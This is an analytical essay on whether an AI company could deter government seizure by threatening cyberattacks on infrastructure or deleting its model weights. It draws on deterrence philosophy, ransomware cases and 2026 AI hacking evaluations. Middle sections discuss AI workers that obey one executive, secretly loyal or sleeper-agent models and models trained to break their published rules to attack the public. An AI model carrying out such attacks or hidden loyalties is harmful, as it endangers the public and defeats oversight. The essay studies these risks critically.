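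Kavka's paper is about defenders who can't bluff, such as a nuclear power whose enemy has good spies. He defines a "special deterrent situation" as one in which the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act, and this intention would very likely prevent it. The threatened harm is about as great as the harm it would prevent, or smaller. If the threat failed, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out.

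1. Forming the intention will very likely prevent a terrible injustice, and probably nothing else will.
2. There is only a small risk that the defender will end up harming the innocent.
3. When so much harm and injustice is at stake and the risk of doing evil is small, one ought to do whatever has the best expected consequences.
4. So the defender ought to form the intention.
5. Carrying it out would nevertheless be wrong.
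6. It can therefore be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do.

Kavka's view contradicts the common belief that intending a wrong is itself wrong. He argues that most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but an intention to retaliate can itself keep the attacker away, in which case the retaliation never happens.

He goes on to argue that a good and rational defender can't form this intention.

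1. The defender knows that there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.
2. A good person treats conclusive moral reasons as deciding what to do.
3. A rational person doesn't intend to act against the reasons that he or she takes to be decisive.
4. So a good and rational person can't intend to retaliate.

Kavka concludes that such a defender would have to become a worse person on purpose. He suggests something like a reeducation program to make the defender care more about revenge than about innocent lives.

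The moral part of this is little help to an AI firm. In a seizure with compensation, managers lose control and shareholders lose some money, while a serious cyberattack could cut off hospitals. The firm isn't in a special deterrent situation, because the harm it threatens is much greater than the harm it would prevent. It might be in one if a government wanted the models in order to abolish elections, but the usual dispute is over contracts or equity.

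The firm's managers know in advance that retaliating would be both wrong and against their own interests. Kavka's reasoning implies that, if they are rational, they can't sincerely intend to retaliate.

Gauthier argued in 1984, in reply to Kavka, that retaliating could be rational even when it did the defender no good. MacIntosh reconstructs his argument in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991).

1. It is rational to do whatever best serves one's aims.
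2. Forming the intention to retaliate best serves the defender's aims, because it will probably prevent the attack.
3. So it is rational to form the intention.
4. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
5. So it must be rational to retaliate if the threat fails.

Gauthier also explained how a person could come to act this way. An intention to retaliate deters only if it will guide what the defender does later, so the defender benefits from becoming someone who chooses the most useful disposition and then acts on it without reconsidering. On this view, retaliating is rational because it was rational to adopt the disposition to retaliate.

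As MacIntosh points out, the argument sounds like wishful thinking, because retaliation doesn't become rational just because it would be useful if it were. One can also run the argument in the opposite direction. If retaliating is irrational, and nobody can rationally intend something irrational, then the intention is irrational too. MacIntosh also reports a reply by the philosopher Mark Vorobej that accepts Gauthier's talk of dispositions. Before an attack, it is most useful to be disposed to retaliate, but once the attack has happened, it is most useful to be disposed not to. Someone who acted on the most useful disposition would therefore switch after the attack, and would know this beforehand.

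The philosopher David Lewis (1984) makes a simpler objection in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*. He argues that forming an intention to retaliate can be right even if retaliating later would be wrong, because they are separate acts. Lewis accepts that the intention might cause the retaliation. But he also observes that nobody acquires an intention just by saying "I shall" in the right tone of voice, because something has to change in what the person wants.

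In 1994 Gauthier withdrew much of his defense. He compared threats with assurances, using the example of two farmers who agree to help each other with the harvest. The farmer who gets help first can keep his word and still be better off than if he had made no promise. But carrying out a failed threat normally leaves the threatener worse off than if he had never made it.

Gauthier still allowed for threats that belong to a profitable policy, like the one against price-cutting. But he excluded what he called apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. That person would lose more than the policy had ever gained, so a rational person could not sincerely make such a threat. A company seems to be in this position if carrying out its threat would send its managers to prison and end its business.

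### Anger and conviction

MacIntosh rejects Gauthier's argument but thinks retaliation can be rational for another reason. If a person would do better by having different preferences, it may be rational to acquire them. Someone who had come to want revenge for its own sake would then get what they wanted by retaliating. In the tree, such a preference would raise the firm's payoff from retaliating above −100, and officials would have to take the threat seriously.

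It may be easier to find such a person than to become one. Kavka notes that a defender can make a threat more believable by handing it over to people known to be eager to punish. Blair describes an American counterpart to Perimeter that relied on people, with US commanders authorized to order nuclear retaliation themselves if they lost contact with the national leadership. An AI firm could appoint a famously vindictive chief executive, or leave the decision to an angry founder living abroad.

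Countries can count on this kind of anger more than companies can. Lewis thinks that vengefulness is closely tied to loving one's country and treating its enemies as one's own. An officer whose country has been destroyed has little left to lose, while engineers at a seized company still have their savings, their families and probably their jobs. Many of them would also be citizens of the country they were supposed to attack. The steel company presidents of 1952 only sued, but this is weak evidence about AI executives, because the presidents had good reason to expect a fair hearing and had no weapon comparable to a strong cyber model.

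Retaliating out of anger at a government would also mostly hurt other people. Lewis makes this point about nuclear retaliation against the Soviet Union, most of whose victims would have had no part in the decision to attack. An engineer who was furious with the president might hold back after seeing that the hospital patients who would be harmed had no part in the decision to seize the firm.

Conviction could be a more dependable motive. Some employees may believe that the government would use the model to do something terrible, and that retaliating after the seizure might still prevent it. Lewis says the paradox disappears when retaliation serves a genuine purpose. Destroying the model would serve one, but disrupting the banks would not unless it somehow kept the state from using the model. So conviction makes a threat against the firm's own assets more believable than a threat against the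 public.

But anger and conviction also weaken the firm's assurance that it won't retaliate unless it is seized, because a manager who ignores the consequences of retaliating after a seizure may also ignore them in a contract dispute.

### Who would carry out the order

The tree treats the firm as one person, but a chief executive who decided to retaliate would need help. Suppose the attack requires five people, each with a 50% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all five obey is about 3%. Even if the attack were certain to work, each person would have to be about 82% likely to obey for the overall probability to reach the threshold of 0.37.

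The firm would have to prepare its retaliation before the seizure, so people who knew of the plan could also inform the state in advance. If 20 people knew and each had a 10% chance of reporting it, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did.

In practice, people watch one another to decide what to do. In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that most soldiers in a military coup don't want to fight their own side, so they try to work out who will win and then join them. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that they have already succeeded. If nobody contradicts them, a small part of the army can be enough to carry out the coup.

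After a seizure, this effect would work against the firm. Officials would be in the building, and everyone would expect the state to prevail. An engineer ordered to attack would have to guess whether colleagues would obey. If they seemed likely to refuse, obeying would mean taking the blame almost alone.

The directors could dismiss a chief executive who proposed retaliation, and would have a strong motive to do so, because the owners would stand to receive compensation. Investors who heard of the plan would have the same motive to report it. The cloud provider could switch off the computers even if it only suspected an attack. The firm could not quickly replace the data centers, though it might be able to replace an engineer who refused to take part.

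### Replacing people who refuse with AI

AI could change this by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has always limited what a leader can do. AI systems that could replace them, and that obeyed a single person, would remove this limit.

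The Forethought report is about people who want to take over a state, and it lists the heads of leading AI projects among those most likely to try. Its reasoning also applies to a firm that wants to threaten a state. A chief executive whose AI workers could run a cyberattack would not need five willing engineers, and fewer people would know enough to inform the government. Davidson and his co-authors were writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts, which they thought might plausibly arrive within five or ten years. By 2026, models such as Mythos had already surpassed people at some cybersecurity tasks.

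By default, AI workers would not obey every order. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a firm replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but management argues that these would hurt productivity. Such a system should still refuse to attack a power grid, because that is illegal. But it might agree to train the next model to be loyal to the chief executive if no law forbade it.

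The extreme case is a secret loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve everyone but really works for one person. A chief executive could have one generation of AI workers build the loyalty into the next, until systems throughout the government had it too. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide what they are trained to do until the right moment. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought it would be very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the known methods took a lot of work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. They expected secret loyalties to become easier to insert as AI took over AI research.

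A secret loyalty would be more useful for a coup than for deterrence, because someone plotting a coup can keep it secret. A firm has to reveal it to deter the state, and auditors will then start looking for it. The police could also arrest the person the AI is loyal to and press them to call off the attack. If the AI was built to attack without waiting for an order, it would be a doomsday machine, with the same risk of false alarms.

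Obedient AI workers would not solve the original problem either. They would make an order to retaliate more likely to succeed, but someone would still have to give it, and that person would still be choosing between −100 and −300. The state could also use AI workers to replace staff who resigned after a seizure.

The rules that AI firms publish for their models also give officials some reason to doubt that a model trained on those rules would carry out an attack for its maker. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, forbids them to help attack critical infrastructure such as power grids and financial systems, or to help anyone seize power illegitimately. In the January 2026 version, the rule about seizing power applies even to requests from Anthropic. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has listed creating cyber weapons among the harms its models must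 never facilitate.

A model's rules are not a complete safeguard against the firm carrying out its threat, because the firm writes them and can train a model without them. Forethought notes that employees at AI companies already get access to "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails. It may also be unclear what the rules require during a seizure. A model trained to obey the law might face officials with an order, managers who call the order illegal and a court that has not yet ruled. It might then have reason to refuse both sides' instructions, but the dispute would hardly make an attack on the public lawful.

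The firm would probably have to train its AI workers to break its own published rules before it could rely on them to carry out the threat. Forethought recommends that AI systems used for research refuse to insert secret loyalties, and that outside groups test whether models follow their rules. If people still did much of the training, they could also refuse, or tell the government what the chief executive had asked them to build.

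## The threat of cyber disruption

Whoever ordered the attack, it would have to hurt the state enough to outweigh the gain from seizing the firm, which in the running example means an expected harm of 110. By late 2026, frontier models could break into carefully built networks without human help. But causing a blackout takes more than breaking in, and governments have put up with serious cyberattacks without giving the attackers what they wanted.

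### What the models can do

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, measures their hacking ability on simulated computer networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in which the institute deliberately left a way in for models to find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

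It then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately plant a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models attacked the network without human help. The times and costs below come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

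| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about 5% of the time. But money would hardly limit a frontier firm, since a thousand such attacks at $168 each would cost $168,000.

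The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. The safeguards matter less for a threat by the firm itself, because the firm controls them.

OpenAI reserves its highest cyber risk rating, Critical, for models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating and that the institute said its results supported the rating.

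The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy tasks, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". So the best models had improved quickly but still failed most of the harder tasks.

Models have also broken into real systems without anyone intending it. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of them got in through basic security lapses, which are common in real organizations.

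### From a simulated network to a power grid

Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security team to notice and stop an attack. Real defenders vary widely in how they respond. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tested two infrastructure organizations at the same time. Staff at one disconnected infected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The testers still reached the most sensitive systems at both, despite the first organization's quick response.

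Other features of the test make it hard to say whether a real network would be easier or harder to attack. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz notes that a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

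The models also only had to gain control of the research computers, without damaging anything or preventing repairs. Causing a blackout requires more than control of an office network, because a power company has separate equipment, operators who may be able to run it by hand, and engineers who start repairs at once. If a model has a 90% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then escaping notice and a 50% chance of causing lasting disruption, its overall chance of success is about 23%. Even if the firm were certain to try, that would be below the 37% it needs in the running example.

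If the firm attacked ten independent targets at those odds, it would have about a 93% chance of seriously disrupting at least one. But disrupting one water company would do much less harm than the example assumes, and the firm would need many attacks to succeed at about the same time to cause that much.

Past attacks give some idea of how much damage cyber disruption can do. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, caused damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion. It was probably the costliest cyberattack on record, yet $10 billion is less than 1% of Anthropic's target valuation of $1.4 trillion. The valuation is only a rough guide to what a state would gain by seizing the company, and the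 political harm from closed hospitals can't be measured in dollars. Still, an attack as damaging as NotPetya might not deter a government that badly wanted the models.

The harm could in principle be much larger. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at the University of Cambridge published *Business Blackout*, a scenario in which a cyberattack leaves 93 million people in the northeastern United States without power. They put the cost to the economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an even broader attack in 2030 that also stops banks, flights and phones. It argues that progress in AI makes such an attack plausible, but also notes that American electricity comes from more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids, which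 might be hard to disable at once. Divided control could slow the recovery, however, since private companies own most infrastructure and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has no clear authority to direct other agencies in a crisis.

Nobody has carried out an attack like that, with or without AI. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a "marked rise" in attacks that used AI, but none exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Ordinary criminals probably don't have the best models with the safeguards off, so their attacks may understate what a frontier firm could do.

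### The weaknesses in cryptography

A firm might threaten to break cryptography, which is more fundamental than a company network because it keeps messages and payments private and lets computers check who they are dealing with. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

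In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

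Both companies told the US government before they told the public, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal offices had announced that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries, and they also judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Very few outsiders could check this. Soghoian (2026) understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that everyone else has to work from fragments of information.

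A secret of this kind would be unusually useful to a firm threatening a government, because the firm could reveal that it knew of the weakness and still have time to exploit it. A software company can fix an ordinary flaw with an update, but replacing cryptography means changing systems all over the world. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards. After the discovery they aimed to finish in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will surely take longer.

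But both firms handed the secret to the government most likely to seize them. They gave defenders a head start and gave up whatever leverage the secret might have provided. The disclosure is weak evidence of how they would behave under threat of seizure, since neither firm faced one at the time. It does fit the expectation that an American AI firm would normally report a dangerous discovery to the authorities. The two companies also made similar discoveries within months of each other, so neither could be confident of keeping such a secret to itself.

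### Whether cyberattacks win concessions

Even if the firm could do serious damage, its threat would work only if officials would rather give in or hold back than put up with that damage. The best-known evidence comes from *Cyber Strategy* (2018), in which the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examine 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014.

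The researchers sorted the operations by purpose. Disruption is cheap harassment, such as knocking a website offline for a while. Espionage steals information. Degradation does lasting damage to a rival's systems, as when the Stuxnet worm wrecked Iranian centrifuges. They then recorded whether the target made a concession, defined as a change in behavior that helped the attacker strategically. About one operation in twenty produced a concession.

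*Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano et al., 2018) concluded that all three kinds of operation usually fail to win political concessions. According to a passage quoted in Comment Central's review of the book, only costly and complex degradation attacks tend to succeed. A later version of the book's dataset, which runs to 2016, has 272 operations, of which 148 were espionage, 89 disruption and only 35 degradation. When concessions did occur, the attacker was usually also using diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions or military threats. An AI firm has no army and can't impose sanctions, although it can refuse to supply its services.

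The researchers counted attacks that happened, so their figures would leave out any threats that deterred the target without an attack. One in twenty is therefore closer to the chance that retaliation would get the company back after a seizure than to the chance that a threat would prevent one. Many of the operations were also spying, which seldom aims to win a concession. None of the attackers had models comparable to those of 2026.

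In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan (2017) explain why cyber threats might be weak even when the attacks work. In cyberspace, states have trouble making their demands clear, their threats believable and their assurances convincing. They keep their cyber capabilities secret so that rivals can't defend against them. A victim may take an attack for an accident or blame the wrong country. Attackers are often unsure how much damage they will do or how long it will last.

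Borghard and Lonergan still think cyber operations can be useful for coercion, especially for wearing down an opponent's forces, blocking its plans or cutting leaders off from those they command. They think cyber operations are less likely to work by punishing a population until its leaders give in, which is what an AI firm would threaten to do.

A firm could avoid some of the communication problems by telling officials exactly what it was threatening and why, and nobody would wonder who was responsible. But states often like cyberattacks because they can deny them, and a firm that had announced its threat would lose that protection.

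An expanded dataset that Valeriano and four colleagues prepared for publication in 2023 covers incidents up to 2020. More recent evidence about private attackers comes from ransomware, in which criminals lock up or steal an organization's data and demand payment. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, found that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 but only 23% did in the third quarter of 2025. By then, victims had better backups and less faith in criminals' promises. Coveware's clients may not be typical, but the fall suggests that victims of repeated cyber extortion learn to resist it.

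### Conti and Costa Rica

The closest case to a firm threatening a state with cyber harm involved Conti, a Russian-speaking criminal group that ran a ransomware business with salaried staff and managers. The US government estimated that by January 2022 Conti had attacked more than 1,000 victims and collected over $150 million.

In April 2022, Conti broke into the Costa Rican government's networks, beginning with the finance ministry. It demanded $10 million and threatened to publish taxpayers' data. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems, and officials and businesses went back to paper forms. Goods piled up at the borders, and by one estimate exporters and importers lost roughly $30 million a day.

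President Carlos Alvarado, who had only weeks left in office, refused to pay. Conti published most of the stolen data and attacked more agencies. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on his first day, May 8, and later said the country was at war. He said the attacks had affected 27 institutions. Conti doubled its demand to $20 million, urged Costa Ricans to take to the streets until their government paid, and said it was determined to overthrow the government.

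The government refused to pay and stayed in power. The United States, Spain and private companies helped it restore its systems over the following weeks and months. Refusing was expensive, and it didn't prevent another attack. On May 31, a different ransomware group, Hive, attacked the public health service, which switched off its digital records and had to cancel tens of thousands of appointments.

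On May 6, two days before the emergency, the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders and $5 million for information leading to arrests. Conti was already in trouble. After it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February, someone leaked its internal messages, and victims began to fear that paying it would violate sanctions. In May it began shutting down, and its members moved to smaller groups. The security company AdvIntel argued that the leaders had already decided to close Conti and attacked Costa Rica mainly for publicity. If so, they may never have expected to be paid, and the case is weaker evidence about how states respond to serious demands.

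Costa Rica is still an example of a small state refusing a demand, in this case for $20 million, that was tiny compared with the damage. Paying might not have restored its systems, and would have shown other criminals that it was willing to pay. A government under cyberattack that returned an AI company to its owners would have the same worry, and would be giving up something worth far more than $20 million.

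The case is less helpful on deterrence because Conti attacked first and made its demands afterward. Conti's leaders were also probably in Russia, where neither Costa Rica nor the United States could arrest them. The managers of an American AI firm would not have that advantage.

### Colonial Pipeline

Companies have been more willing to pay. On May 7, 2021, the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attack hit the company's business computers, and Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, agreed to pay 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. He later told senators that it was the hardest decision of his career, but he believed it was right for the country. The decryption tool the hackers sent in return was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups.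 Colonial restarted the pipeline on May 12, after panic buying had emptied thousands of gas stations.

Unlike the company, the federal government tried to punish the attackers. DarkSide said publicly that it wanted to make money, not to cause problems for society. Within about a week of the attack, it said that it had lost access to its servers and some of its money and was closing. On June 7, the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin, which were worth only about $2.3 million by then because the price had fallen. In November, the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about the group's leaders.

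Joseph Blount, Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, had to get one pipeline running, and a $4.4 million ransom was cheap compared with a longer shutdown. The government also had to consider attacks on other pipelines, so it had good reason to punish DarkSide, the group responsible. An AI firm that threatened retaliation to prevent a seizure would be threatening the government. It might do better to frighten companies into lobbying against the seizure, since they are more likely to give in, but it would then depend on their influence over the government.

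### Proving the capability without losing it

A firm can prove its threat by revealing a software flaw it could exploit, but the government can then fix the flaw. Without proof, officials may think the firm is bluffing.

One reply is that a firm can now demonstrate a general hacking skill instead of a specific flaw. The Zero Energy result showed governments that two OpenAI models could find their own way into a hardened network, without giving anyone a list of flaws to fix in a real one. A firm could invite an independent laboratory to test its model and publish the score. But this evidence might convince officials that the model could get in somewhere while leaving them confident that the grid would stay up and that their own security teams would make real networks harder to breach than an unguarded simulation.

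Slow repairs also help the firm. A weakness in widely used cryptography may remain exploitable long after its disclosure, and so may an ordinary flaw if organizations neglect their updates. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update by November 2026, and that the Linux kernel's developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Many older systems will not receive such fixes quickly. The firm's threat therefore lasts for months or a few years and then fades, so a patient government could harden its networks and seize the firm later.

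Announcing the threat could do some of the harm. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), conflicting warnings about encryption rattled financial markets in the week before the joint statement, even though everyone concerned was trying to keep the public calm. If a firm announced that it could break the cryptography banks use and might do so, investors would probably sell at once. The state would then suffer part of the punishment while it was still leaving the firm alone, which would give it less reason to hold back.

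### When the state has the same model

The state might use an equally good model to find and close the firm's planned routes of attack. Governments often get early access to new models. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered $100 million in credits to more than 150 companies and the US government so that they could use Mythos to find flaws before its wider release. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before its launch. If one firm threatened the state, the firm's competitors would also have strong reasons to help the state.

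The AI Security Institute found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. That finding covers progress only up to February 2026, and the institute warns that open models may not match the later jumps.

A firm could answer that its lead was too large for defenders to close. It may be right, because a few months' lead can mean a big difference in ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, always did. A state with the July model might have had little idea what the November model could do to its networks. If AI speeds up a firm's own research, a lead of the same length could mean an even larger difference.

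Defenders also need to be much more thorough than attackers. Suppose a system has ten serious flaws, any one of which would let the firm in, and the state's model has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. If the flaws are independent, there is still a 65% chance that at least one remains. To reduce that to about 10%, the model would need a 99% chance of fixing each flaw. David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, gives another reason to expect attackers to benefit more from AI: defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker can let a model experiment on someone else's network, but a hospital can't let one make untested changes to its own.

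A large lead would make the threat more dangerous but might not make it more effective. Officials have to know about a lead before it can deter them, and once they know, they will want the model more and will be more afraid of leaving it in private hands. Suppose the lead doubles the harm in the running example to 600, but also raises the value of the firm to the state from 100 to 200 and the cost of restraint from 30 to 130. A seizure would then be harder to deter, because officials would have to put the chance of successful retaliation at 0.52, up from 0.37, before the threat worked.

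The state could also have the firm's computers disconnected, so it would not need a model that could beat the firm's. A much better model would help the firm only if it could do its damage first, or if the firm had arranged for it to run somewhere else.

### Who would be hurt

Most of the damage from a cyberattack would fall on the public, including many of the firm's own customers, such as the banks and hospitals that buy its models. Customers who heard of the threat would probably look for another supplier straight away, whether or not the government believed it.

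Harming the public could put pressure on a government, since a long blackout could end a president's career. But people can also blame the attacker. Conti openly asked Costa Ricans to turn on their government, and Chaves still refused to pay. Voters who thought the seizure was unjust might be angrier with their own leaders than with the firm, but they would have to care more about the fate of a technology company than about losing their electricity.

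A firm could also limit its threat to government systems. This would be less cruel and perhaps more believable, because employees might be less reluctant to help. But the damage would be hard to contain. Conti's attack on a finance ministry stranded exporters' goods, and NotPetya spread from Ukraine to shipping and drug companies abroad, and even to firms in Russia, which Western governments blamed for the attack. A narrower attack would also hurt the state less, so officials would have to think it more likely to succeed before the threat deterred them.

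## The threat to destroy or withhold what the state wants

A firm could threaten to delete its own models as soon as officials took over, so that the state would gain little by seizing it. This should be easier to believe than a threat to attack the public, because engineers who would refuse to cause a blackout might agree to erase their own work. But the state would lose only what it hoped to gain, and some governments would care little about that loss.

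### What the firm could destroy

The most obvious thing for the firm to threaten to destroy is its model weights. Firms normally store weights encrypted, so the firm could delete the encryption keys and make every copy locked with them unreadable at once. Copies in use would survive, because a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model.

The firm could also delete its training records, such as the data, the code and the notes on which experiments failed. If the records survived, a state that held the computers and kept most of the staff could train the model again and might lose only a few months. Deleting them would lengthen the delay, but the staff would still remember a good deal.

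Copies outside the firm's control are a bigger problem. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, so they have working copies on their machines. A cloud provider under a government order could refuse to delete the weights or could restore them from a backup. It helps the firm that most customers never hold the weights and only send requests over the internet. Government users are more likely to want a model on their own computers. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI could hardly erase that copy without the laboratory's help.

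The firm would also have very little time to act. Officials could arrive without warning, or first get a court order requiring the firm to preserve everything. Destroying property to keep the government from seizing it is a federal crime, so the staff would risk prosecution even though they were harming nobody else.

### When destruction would deter

Let d be the chance, as officials see it, that a seizure leaves them with nothing useful. V, C and Y are still the firm's value to the state, the cost of seizing it and the cost of restraint. The state seizes if

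(1 − d)V − C > −Y

and the threat deters only if d is greater than (V + Y − C) / V.

If V is 100, C is 20 and Y is 30, the threat works only if d exceeds 1.10, which is impossible because d cannot exceed 1. As before, the state prefers a ruined firm to an independent one. If Y is 0 instead, the threat works once d exceeds 0.80.

| Y | C | d must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.90 |
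| 30 | 20 | Impossible |
| 30 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 80 | 0.50 |

The threshold is the same as for a cyberattack, except that V replaces H, the threatened harm. A firm can at least try to threaten a larger cyberattack, but it can't take away more than its assets are worth by destroying them.

The threat can work only if C is greater than Y, meaning that the state would rather leave the assets with the firm than have nobody hold them. A state with the opposite preference would seize the firm even if it expected the firm to destroy the assets first.

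A more valuable model is also harder to protect this way, because officials will accept worse odds of obtaining it. With Y at 0 and C at 20, d has to exceed 0.60 if V is 50, but 0.90 if V is 200.

Extra copies quickly bring d down. Suppose the firm has a 90% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. With two copies, it has an 81% chance of destroying both, which is just enough to deter the state if Y is 0. With three copies, the chance falls to 73%, and the threat fails. This assumes that the firm is certain to try and that only the model is valuable to the state. If the staff and records were worth 30 to the state without the model, even perfect deletion would remove only 70% of V.

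A state that already used the firm's models would lose that service as well as what it hoped to gain from the seizure. If the service is worth B, the threat deters once d exceeds (V + Y − C) / (V + B). With B at 40 and the original numbers, the threshold is 0.79, so a threat that could not work without this dependence might work with it. The government's dependence may therefore be the firm's best protection. Officials could reduce this dependence by buying from a competitor. They could also insist on holding their own copy of the model, which would reduce d as well.

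Compensation makes the threat less believable. Directors who deleted the models would infuriate their shareholders by destroying what the government was about to pay for. A government worried about deletion could make full payment conditional on receiving working models. If officials planned to take the company without paying, as Spencer Ackerman has proposed, the directors would have less to lose by deleting the models.

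### Which governments this might stop

The threat works best against a government that wants the models and does not much fear the firm. If the armed forces want a model for planning and the firm is merely slow to sell it, for example, the government has little to fear from the firm, and deleting the model would remove most of the reason for a seizure. But the armed forces might already have a copy, since they are the officials most likely to have asked for one.

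The threat is useless if the government only wants to stop the firm from having the capability. V is then zero, so d no longer affects the decision, and the state seizes the firm whenever Y is greater than C. Officials might still worry that the deletion would be incomplete, for example because an employee kept a copy, but that would be a reason to act sooner.

A government that wants to redirect the firm is harder to judge. Resignations would hurt it a lot even if nobody deleted anything. It may also be able to buy something similar elsewhere, so that it would gain little by seizing the firm and lose little by leaving it alone. If V is 30, Y is 5 and C is 20, the threat works once d exceeds 0.50. The firm has a fair chance of deterring this government, mainly because the government doesn't want the firm very much.

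### Lavabit

In 2013 Ladar Levison closed Lavabit, his small encrypted email service, rather than go on exposing his users. *In Re* (Agee, 2014), a federal appeals court opinion, recounts the case. On June 28, 2013, a magistrate ordered Lavabit to let the FBI record details of one user's email, such as the addresses and times, but not its contents. A court document with a missed redaction later showed that the user was Edward Snowden, the contractor who had leaked NSA secrets.

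Lavabit used only five pairs of keys to protect the traffic of more than 400,000 users, so giving the FBI the keys to Snowden's traffic would also have exposed everyone else's. Levison delayed the FBI for weeks. He offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and hand it over at the end of the order's 60 days, or earlier if he had time. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check his work. When a judge gave him until August 2 to produce the keys, he delivered an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible.

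On August 5, the judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Two days later Levison handed over the keys, then shut down the service. The government had the keys but no new traffic to decrypt, and it had already lost six weeks of data.

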